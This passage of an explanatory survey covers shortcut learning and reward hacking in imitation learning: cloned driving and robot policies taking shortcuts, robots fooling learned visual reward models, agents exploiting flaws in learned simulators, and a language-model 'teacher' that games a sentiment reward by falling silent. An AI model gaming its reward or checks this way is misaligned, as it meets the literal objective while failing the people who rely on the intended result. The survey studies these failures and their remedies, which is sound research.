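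The Hopper policy trained with the second network alone had about ten times the error of the ordinary clone on held-out demonstrations. It still earned more than twice the reward, 683 against 293, so the cloning loss ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

Extra information can also help. In five of the six tasks, ordinary clones given two frames scored higher than those given one, because a single frame doesn't show speed. The second frame gave the policy information it needed as well as a shortcut.

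### Robots that take images and instructions

Recent tests have found shortcuts in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's standard test reuses the training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions. A robot that replays a memorised movement can therefore score above 90 per cent.

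*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing seven conditions one at a time, including the camera, the arm's starting pose, the layout and the wording of the instruction. The success rate of π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2 per cent to 15.8 when the camera changed and to 6.6 when the arm started in a different pose. It fell less, to 61.0 per cent, when the instructions were reworded. For OpenVLA-OFT, another widely used model, rewording lowered success only from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent.

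To test whether the models were using the language instruction, Fei and colleagues left it blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a group of tasks where the robot picks up a named object, but much worse on long tasks. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the demonstrations had always involved the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

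A policy that succeeds without an instruction is not necessarily flawed. If every training scene goes with one task, the instruction is redundant, and the loss never penalises a policy for ignoring it. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. When a generic command such as "do something" replaced every instruction, π0 still succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time on the tasks with named objects, but only 2.2 per cent of the time on a group of tasks that share a single scene, where it could not tell from the image which task to do.

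Zhou and colleagues found that when they took a bottle of salad dressing out of the scene, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same movement as before. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero when objects swapped places, while the newer π0.5 scored 38 per cent on one group of tasks.

Their results for changed tasks may overstate how much the models ignore instructions, because of a flaw in the test. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found that the benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. With the usual test programs, a robot would therefore receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal, so it would fail if it obeyed. It is unclear which published scores this affected. In an independent re-run, π0.5 scored 4 per cent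 on changed tasks with the old instruction and 26 per cent with the correct one, which is still low.

Singh and Kanjilal's own model, RageVLA, learned from altered demonstrations in which almost every object had moved. It also receives a list of the objects it detects and their positions. They compared it with a version of π0.5 trained on the original demonstrations, moving the object to be picked up by increasing distances along one axis:

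| Distance moved | 0 cm | 7 cm | 14 cm | 21 cm | 28 cm | 35 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, success (%) | 100 | 91 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| RageVLA, success (%) | 96.5 | 98 | 88 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 44.5 |

At 35 centimetres the object was out of the arm's reach in half the attempts, and RageVLA succeeded in 83 per cent of the rest. To check that RageVLA wasn't replaying movements, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in its list and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. The comparison does not separate the effects of the varied data and the list, and all of it was done in simulation.

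Other models have also improved. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus, and *APT* (2026) reports 80.1 per cent for its own model on changed layouts and 77.6 per cent on reworded instructions. A model can score well on average across such changes and still rely on a shortcut that only a particular change would reveal. For example, π0.5 scored between 8 and 38 per cent on the four groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks in which objects swap places.

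### Separating a shortcut from plain failure

A robot that fails in a new scene may be following the wrong cue, or it may be unable to act competently there at all. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, built a test to distinguish the two. They trained π0 on a real arm with two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then gave the instruction for one task from the other's viewpoint. A robot that used the camera position to choose its task would competently do the wrong one. People rated how strongly the robot did this at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did the right task only 20 per cent of the time.

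Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both positions. The shortcut rating fell to 0 and success rose to 75 per cent, although the new recordings included neither of the combinations in the test and showed only that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task.

The same work gives a formula for how well an irrelevant factor predicts the task. Suppose a dataset has two equal halves that share no tasks or viewpoints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between task and viewpoint is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the two halves, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each half, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each half, freely combined, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. Adding viewpoints without combining them freely with the tasks does not have this benefit.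 When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, one model's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

The choice of model, as well as the data, can affect whether a policy takes a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran a similar two-viewpoint test in simulation, with several models trained on the same demonstrations. They counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl suggested by the viewpoint than to the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, a small model, took no shortcuts. Among its variants, the one built on PaliGemma, the vision-language network inside π0, took the most. Neither the size of the vision-language network nor its general ability predicted how often a model took shortcuts.

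### Whether a shortcut counts as gaming

Wen and colleagues wrote that a copycat "learns to cheat". Others would call its behaviour a failure to generalise, since a cloned policy pursues no score once it is running. The car that waits at a green light gains nothing by waiting, and if someone stopped it from doing so, it would not look for another way to wait. On this view, it has learned a pattern from the recordings that does not hold on the road. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work rejected even the term "causal confusion". That work attributed the failure to covariate shift driven by feedback, in which the policy's own actions change the inputs it later receives.

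This account fits compounding error well, and it also fits the steady decline in π0.5's performance as the object moves away from its usual place. It suggests a remedy, which is to gather data from the situations the robot will meet.

The argument for calling it gaming is that the training process does have a score. Training minimises the loss, and a network that uses the shortcut was easier to reach than one that reproduces the demonstrator's reasoning. Krakovna and colleagues' definition requires only that a system meet the literal objective without the intended result, and it does not mention a motive. This explains why a lower loss can go with worse driving. The copycat generalises very well in the textbook sense, because it predicts held-out demonstrations accurately. More recordings of the same kind may not help either. In the robot system that *Deploying Embodied Model with Online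 Residual Imitation* studies, the network can produce part of the required output exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

The two accounts are compatible because one describes the running policy and the other the training that produced it. "Gaming" is the better word for the brake light and copycat cases, where the loss favoured the wrong rule, but it does not fit a robot that drifts off course through small errors. The word is also misleading if it suggests that a cloned policy will continue to look for loopholes after training, or that a more capable network must take more shortcuts, a pattern Gerigk and colleagues did not find.

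The choice of word affects what designers test. Designers worried about generalisation look for ways the real setting will differ from the recordings. To check for gaming, they look for the easiest rule that would achieve the same loss, then set up a case where that rule and the intended one lead to different actions.

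## Exploiting a reward or a simulator learned from demonstrations and video

Unlike behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation train a policy to maximise a learned reward, which pushes the policy to exploit any mistakes in that reward.

### How a program learns a reward

Abbeel and Ng's method matches features, which are quantities the designer chooses to measure in each run, such as metres driven and cups delivered. The program adjusts each feature's weight in the reward, training a new policy each time, until the robot's averages are close to the person's. But a robot can match these averages and still break a rule the person followed. If the person always passes one metre from the staircase, a robot that passes at two metres on half its runs and at the very edge on the other half has the same average distance.

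In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from the discriminator, a network trained to tell the robot's steps from the person's. The reward measures how closely the robot imitates the person, and it changes as the discriminator trains.

A third kind of reward comes from a model that scores progress in video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one on more than a million recordings of robots and people. In a successful recording of T frames, the target score for frame t is t/T, so the model learns to treat the task as half done at frame 4 of 8, whatever happens in that frame. This label requires no human annotation, but it makes no sense for a failed attempt, which may make progress and then lose it. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs include a real failure, others include a successful video run partly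 backwards, and others include a video of a different task, which gets a target score of zero.

### Survival bias

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial imitation can reward a robot for never finishing. The common reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative, and the usual software implicitly gives zero once a run has ended, so an extra step can raise the total but never lower it.

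Suppose the cup robot copies the person so well that the discriminator cannot tell them apart, and D is 0.5 everywhere. Each step then earns −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. With a discount γ of 0.99, a robot that delivers the cup in ten steps earns

0.69 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) ≈ 6.6.

A robot that circles near the table forever earns a reward of 0.69/(1 − 0.99), or about 69. That is about ten times what it gets for delivering the cup, which the person did in every recording.

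In practice the discriminator would keep training, and D would fall in the places where the robot circles. Kostrikov and colleagues show that this may not be enough to stop the circling. In their example, the person goes from A to B and then to the goal, while the learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives no reward for the backward step, because the person never took it. The step from A to B makes up half of both the person's and the learner's steps, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The final step makes up half of the person's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. With γ at 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 in total and the direct route 1.78.

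The correction is to learn a reward for having finished. Kostrikov and colleagues add an *absorbing state*, which the robot enters when a run ends and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, so the discriminator can learn a reward for it as for any other. If that reward is r_end, the last step of a run is worth

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_end/(1 − γ).

If D is 0.5 in the absorbing state too, the robot that delivers the cup earns 6.6 on the way and 62.7 afterwards, or about 69 in total. Circling for ever earns the same, so the formula no longer gives either behaviour an advantage. D can then rise in the absorbing state, because the person in the demonstrations always reaches it and a circling robot never does, and this makes finishing the better choice.

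Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a block, or push it next to another, as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations, the uncorrected method failed completely, while the corrected one soon learned to imitate the person. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports a milder case, in which Ho and Ermon's method learned to land a simulated spacecraft from some starting conditions but hovered at the goal from others.

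Using ln D as the reward can reverse the bias. This reward is never positive, so each step lowers the robot's total and the robot does best by ending the run quickly, even by falling over. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards which can take either sign overcome both biases. But Kostrikov and colleagues found that one such reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), still needed the absorbing state in their tests. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises a clumsy learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner may end its runs early.

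The bias is easy to miss because it sometimes helps. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, staying upright is most of the task. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, used no demonstrations, and still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioural cloning did. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) removed the demonstrations from the discriminator's training, and the agent still solved several maze tasks that the ordinary method failed to solve. The mazes ended when the agent reached the goal, so a penalty on every step was enough to teach it to go there.

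A good score on such a task therefore doesn't show that a method has learned from the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) exposes the problem with a pair of tiny tests in which the agent can keep going or end the run early. Each step is worth +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so a biased method does well on one and badly on the other. The correction also has drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a task with an end into an endless one and requires changes to the environment, and Dsouza notes that the extra marker is hard to add when the input is an image.

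### Policies that fool a visual reward model

Learned visual rewards can substantially improve how well real robots perform. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used one to train a robot arm, raising its success rate from 5 to 50 per cent at picking up and placing a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. Rewards assigned by people still worked better. In a test on another arm, Liang and colleagues raised success from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

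In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between learned reward and real success on 40 tasks, nearly all of them simulated. Each robot began with random actions and learned only from a model's scores of its progress. When the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro did the scoring, most failures were reward hacking, in which the robot scored high but made little real progress. Robots reached at least 50 per cent success on seven tasks with GPT-5, five with Gemini and 24 with SOLE-R1, a model that Schroeder and colleagues trained for the purpose. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from scores too flat or noisy to learn from.

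All the models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit for states that only looked nearly finished, such as a gripper close to an object it had not grasped. A model trained on few real failures has little basis for telling a near miss from a success. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert videos and simple reversals, reward hacking increased substantially.

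Demonstrations can still help correct a general-purpose model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses them to improve the model's prompt. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the original prompt produced frequent false positives and a weaker policy. With the improved prompt, the policy succeeded about as often as it did with a hand-defined success test.

A rising success rate can also hide the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, asked a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and trained it on Robometer's scores. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent. Failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6,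 which is within the margin of error. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Reward used in training | Success (%) | Wrong-drawer failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True task completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on altered images | 18.3 | 10.8 |

The wrong-drawer rates for Robometer and true completion differ by 14.2 points. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but the simulated runs show a difference in the same direction.

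The usual accuracy check did not reveal the fault. Given one success and one failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Most failures achieved almost nothing and received low scores, which raised the average and made the model look accurate.

Luo and colleagues explain the growth in wrong-drawer failures with a standard formula for training that penalises departure from the starting policy. Let τ be a whole run, π₀(τ) its probability before training, r(τ) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each run a probability proportional to

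π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β}.

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Training therefore made both outcomes more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy lay nearby. Using the same reasoning, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted before training which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of runs, and in the other two they disappeared.

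Their repair, the last row of the table, changes the pictures that Robometer scores. After each simulated run, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the frames again, and Robometer scores the new frames. The upper drawer then appears where it started, so opening it earns much less. On the starting policy's runs, the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all runs. The repair works well, but the designers had to supply the assumption that unnamed objects don't count. It also needs a simulator during training, and it would remove the credit for a necessary step such as moving a box out of the way. Luo and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, but it failed on the drawers because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

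### What the video leaves out

The best-known example of a robot exploiting a camera angle involved learning from human feedback rather than demonstrations. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators could not judge depth well enough to see the difference, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them. A reward model trained on video has the same difficulty judging depth.

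Ordinary internet video lacks depth information, as *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) points out, so a program has to estimate it from the picture. Video doesn't record force either, and McCarthy and colleagues note that skilled handling may also depend on the body's sense of its own position. A robot that sets a cup down gently can produce almost the same frames as one that bangs it down nearly hard enough to break it. If the reward model scores only the frames, nothing in further training favors the gentle robot.

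Events outside the camera's view cannot affect the score either. If the camera shows only the table, a robot that knocks over a lamp on the way still gets the full score for the cup task. More cameras help, but someone has to decide what they should cover.

Information about what people intend has to come from outside the video itself. *VideoDex* (2022), which trains robot hands on videos of people, relies on datasets in which crowd workers have labelled what each person is doing. A worker may write "carry the cup to the table" but is unlikely to add "without crossing the rug", because nobody in the video crosses it.

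For enforcing rules, the reward's most serious omission is a penalty for harm. The target t/T rises steadily through a good recording and has no separate term for harm. Liang and colleagues' rewound videos teach the model that undoing the task is bad, and Robometer did lower its score when a robot dropped a marker it was carrying. But crossing the rug doesn't undo the delivery, and it may even make the video look more successful because the robot reaches the table sooner. Luo and colleagues found a related effect when they counted every run in which the robot mistakenly opened the upper drawer, including those in which it also opened the correct one. Training on Robometer raised the share of these runs by 15.7 points and true completion by 5.0, so some of the extra mistakes occurred in runs that counted as successes.

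### Exploiting a learned simulator

A network can also learn from recordings to predict what happens after each action. The policy then trains in this simulated environment instead of the real one, which is faster and safer than using a real robot. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, did this with a scene from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 runs of a program acting at random, rather than people playing.

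In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. The agent also had access to the simulator network's internal memory, which a player of the real game does not, and this made the simulator's flaws easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the flaws harder to exploit by adding randomness to the simulator's predictions. They trained an agent at each of five settings and tested it in the real game, where an agent acting at random averaged 210:

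| Randomness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the learned game | 2,086 | 2,060 | 1,145 | 918 | 732 |
| Score in the real game | 193 | 196 | 868 | 1,092 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent's near-perfect score was due more to this broken simulator than to a clever trick, and in the real game it did slightly worse than an agent acting at random. More randomness gave much better results, until the learned game became too hard. The best setting had to be found by testing agents in the real game, because scores in the learned game were highest at the worst setting.

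In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues retell this case as a warning about newer simulators, whose blind spots "effectively become new laws of physics for the agent". Several recent robot systems train policies inside video generators. According to *WoVR* (2026), these generators can produce plausible but physically wrong footage in which a robot succeeds when it would really fail, and reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for exploiting the error. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a simulator that was accurate at the start can also become unreliable as the policy changes, because it fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits.

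One remedy in the survey is to run the updated policy and add its recordings to the simulator's training data. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each simulated run is and gives doubtful runs less weight. This improved results on simulated robot tasks, but the estimate relies on hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and these may miss some kinds of error.

With either remedy, the robot still doesn't learn that the rug is off limits. A simulator trained on the fifty cup deliveries has no data about the rug, so it might show the wheels gliding across when they would really catch on the edge. Giving less weight to doubtful runs would discourage the robot from crossing the rug, but also from using the permitted floor behind the sofa, since the recordings cover neither. New recordings would correct the physics only after a robot had driven on the rug. Even a perfect simulator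 would show only what happens on the rug, and the owner might object to something that no camera records.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

In all these cases, training maximises a *proxy reward*, while the designers care about a *true reward* that they have not written down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when increasing one can never reduce the other. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the proxy reward under policy π, and J₂(π) that of the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

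J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that gives one point for the attic and none for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Adding a point for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, provided the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't, because no choice of rooms then scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

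That proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's expected total is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by how often the policy visits (counting later visits for less). Both rewards therefore give totals that are linear in these visit counts. If a set of policies allows small changes in every direction, some change will raise one total and lower the other, unless the two rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. Restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't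 help, since small changes in every direction remain possible. However, useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set containing policies that behave differently.

Demonstrations rarely determine the reward, so a learned reward is very unlikely to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning" rather than specifications to optimise. In practice, this means training a policy on the reward in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment. They list imitation learning as one possible alternative to maximising a reward. This is reasonable for behavioural cloning, but imitation methods that learn a reward have the same problem.

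They also say that their definition is arguably too strict. One reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. The definition also counts harmless reversals, in which an elaborate behaviour scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. For example, they say a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, not that training will lead to it, and they noted in 2022 that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions.

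Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should consider how likely training is to reach each policy. Luo and colleagues' check is a practical step in that direction. The designer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes and sees whether the reward model scores a particular failure above the runs it would replace. On the drawer and stacking tasks, the check was right in all nine comparisons, seven of them predicted before training. But it tests only failures that somebody has thought to label, as the researchers did with the wrong drawer. A designer who had never thought of the rug would have no label for crossing it.

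## Reinforcement learning that goes beyond the demonstrations, and limits on how far it may go

The agent that made a key reappear in Montezuma's Revenge maximised the game's own score, so it had no learned reward to exploit. It used a recording of human play only to make that score easier to reach.

### One recorded game as a guide

Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn by trial and error because rewards are rare. To get the first key, a player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They therefore used a recording of a person's game and at first started the agent's practice games near the end of it. Once at least 20 per cent of attempts matched or beat the person's score for the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point slightly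 earlier, and it repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. In a simpler test, a chain of steps with one right action at each, this method made training time grow quadratically with the length of the chain instead of exponentially.

Salimans and Chen, who were novices at the game, made the recording with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, and the agent scored 74,500 in about 12. Much of its game resembled theirs, but it collected more diamonds, and when a key reappeared after some time, it used the key to continue by a different route.

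Nothing in the training discouraged this. The recording determined where each practice game began and what score the agent had to match, but any route to that score was equally good. When the program replayed a few recorded steps to set up the agent's memory, it left those steps out of the training data, so the agent never trained to copy them.

The policy was also fragile. Its average score fell to 10,000 when each frame had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action, and to 8,400 when 1 per cent of its actions were random. Salimans and Chen informally observed that such noise lowers human scores too, but by less. This suggests that the agent had learned one precise way through the game rather than how to play it in general. The policy also came from a single successful run. According to the notes published with the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*,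 other runs failed and this one needed a restart from a saved point halfway through, so nobody knows how often such training would find the key.

### Sampling from the best of what people do

Designers who want to improve on the demonstrators without accepting every change the score rewards can limit how far training departs from the demonstrations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A *quantilizer* ranks the things a person might do by their score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best. This is plain imitation when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it becomes maximisation restricted to things that people sometimes do.

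If people do something with probability D, a quantilizer does it with probability at most D/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times theirs. Suppose people break a rule in 1 run out of 10,000 and q is 1 per cent. The quantilizer then chooses among the best 100 of 10,000 typical runs. In the worst case, the run that breaks the rule is one of these, and the violation rate rises to 1 in 100. The rate would stay around 1 in 10,000 if breaking the rule had no effect on the score, but people often break rules because it gets better results.

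The same arithmetic applies to the cup robot. If the person hurries across the rug in one of fifty recordings and the robot samples from the fastest five, the crossing is almost certainly among them, and the rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent. If nobody crosses the rug, D is zero and the quantilizer never crosses it either.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that the guarantee can hold even if the designers' score leaves out harms, provided the demonstrators mostly avoid them. But the score must not leave out unlimited benefits. Otherwise the demonstrations may look acceptable on average only because large hidden benefits in some runs make up for harm in others, and selecting by score can discard the runs with the benefits. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

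Carey also shows that a common alternative, choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and similarity to people, has no such bound. This method can choose the same action every time, however rarely people take it. Quantilizers have a related problem when they make repeated choices, as MIRI notes. If a robot samples afresh from the top 10 per cent at each of three steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as common as it was among people.

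Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a pinball game, the player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Agents trained to maximise the scores gamed all three, and the quantilizers did better than these agents on the true measure. Sampling from the top 1 per cent clearly beat plain imitation on Hopper, the one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the guarantee's conditions. The guarantee applies to exact sampling from what people do, whereas these quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings, and the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four games.

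A recent technique for robots is close to quantilizing. The program draws N candidate actions from a policy trained on demonstrations, scores each one and carries out the best, so at any one choice no action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the original policy. Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), using π0.5 on 60 simulated tasks with safety constraints. Without selection, the robot violated a constraint in 10.3 per cent of episodes. With 75 candidates and accurate scoring, this fell to 4.5 per cent. With errors added to the simulator that did the scoring, it fell only to 9.1 per cent.

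Considering more candidate actions sometimes led to more violations. On a banana task, violations rose from 40 per cent of episodes with five candidates to 80 per cent with fifty, though this was one of the worst cases and each figure comes from ten episodes. Rejecting every candidate that the scorer predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. Under one type of error, the number of unsafe actions that passed this filter rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contains more actions that wrongly look safe. Under another type of error, choosing at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring candidate, reduced violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. No single strength of preference was best in every case.

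### Penalising divergence from an imitator

Language-model developers often use a different limit. They first train a network to imitate text, then train it further on a reward minus a penalty for diverging from that imitator. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the imitator and π the new policy, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

added up over all possible actions or answers a. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. The penalty is infinite if π does something that π₀ never does. Some recent developers leave it out, including those of the models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

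A policy that always does something the imitator does with probability p has a KL divergence from the imitator of at least ln(1/p). For a violation that the imitator commits in 1 run out of 10,000, that is 9.2 nats. A quantilizer with q at 1 per cent has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and its violation rate cannot exceed 1 per cent. But a policy limited only to a KL divergence below 4.6 nats could break the rule in about 57 per cent of runs. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use the whole allowance to make one behaviour much more likely, while a quantilizer limits the increase for every behaviour separately.

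The penalty also measures distance from the imitator, not from the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can make the penalty unreliable. Suppose the cup robot's owner would never cross the rug, but somebody has rearranged the room, and the imitator gives crossing a probability of 1 in 1,000 because no recording rules it out. Always crossing then gives a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the owner. Training forces an imitator to give high probability to what people did, but barely penalizes it for leaving small probabilities on things they would never do.

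Cohen and colleagues prove that more data barely helps with this problem, even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every hypothesis about the demonstrator that a computer program could express, and gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ. One of these programs describes the demonstrator correctly. Another could behave identically until some event happens for the first time, such as a chair blocking the path, and then do whatever earns the most reward. If this second program needs Δ extra bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. Both programs predict the same actions until the event happens, so demonstrations from before then cannot change the ratio of their weights.

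When the chair appears, the imitator must therefore still give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability that depends on Δ. Reinforcement learning can make a policy follow that behaviour from then on, and its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit set by

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward, E is the new event, v is the score the policy has to beat, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything so far, and d is a small constant. The formula does not include the length of the recordings. Longer recordings leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

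The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy can stay close to the imitator. Concluding that such a policy is harmful requires the separate premise that the reward is flawed enough for near-maximal scores to be dangerous. The ideal imitator also differs greatly from any real network, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. One copy played a student, and another, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher whose reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Over a whole conversation, the teacher could diverge from the original model by at most 10 nats in one version and 20 in another. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, because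 once both sides were silent, the original model also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, preferred the untrained teacher in about 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85 per cent with the 10-nat version.

Ten nats corresponds to a behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in that many real conversations, so the trained teacher had probably diverged from real people by more than its limit allowed. This is an estimate, because they did not count such conversations. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour whose probability an imitator overestimates. As they note, it does not show that high-scoring policies are simple in general.

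With the same limit on total divergence, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the average divergence per word was lower. A small average penalty per word therefore offers little reassurance if one early departure changes everything after it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested comparing high-level summaries of what the two models write, since strange behaviour might look strange in summary even if each word is fairly probable, but said this would need testing.

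### An imitator that asks for help

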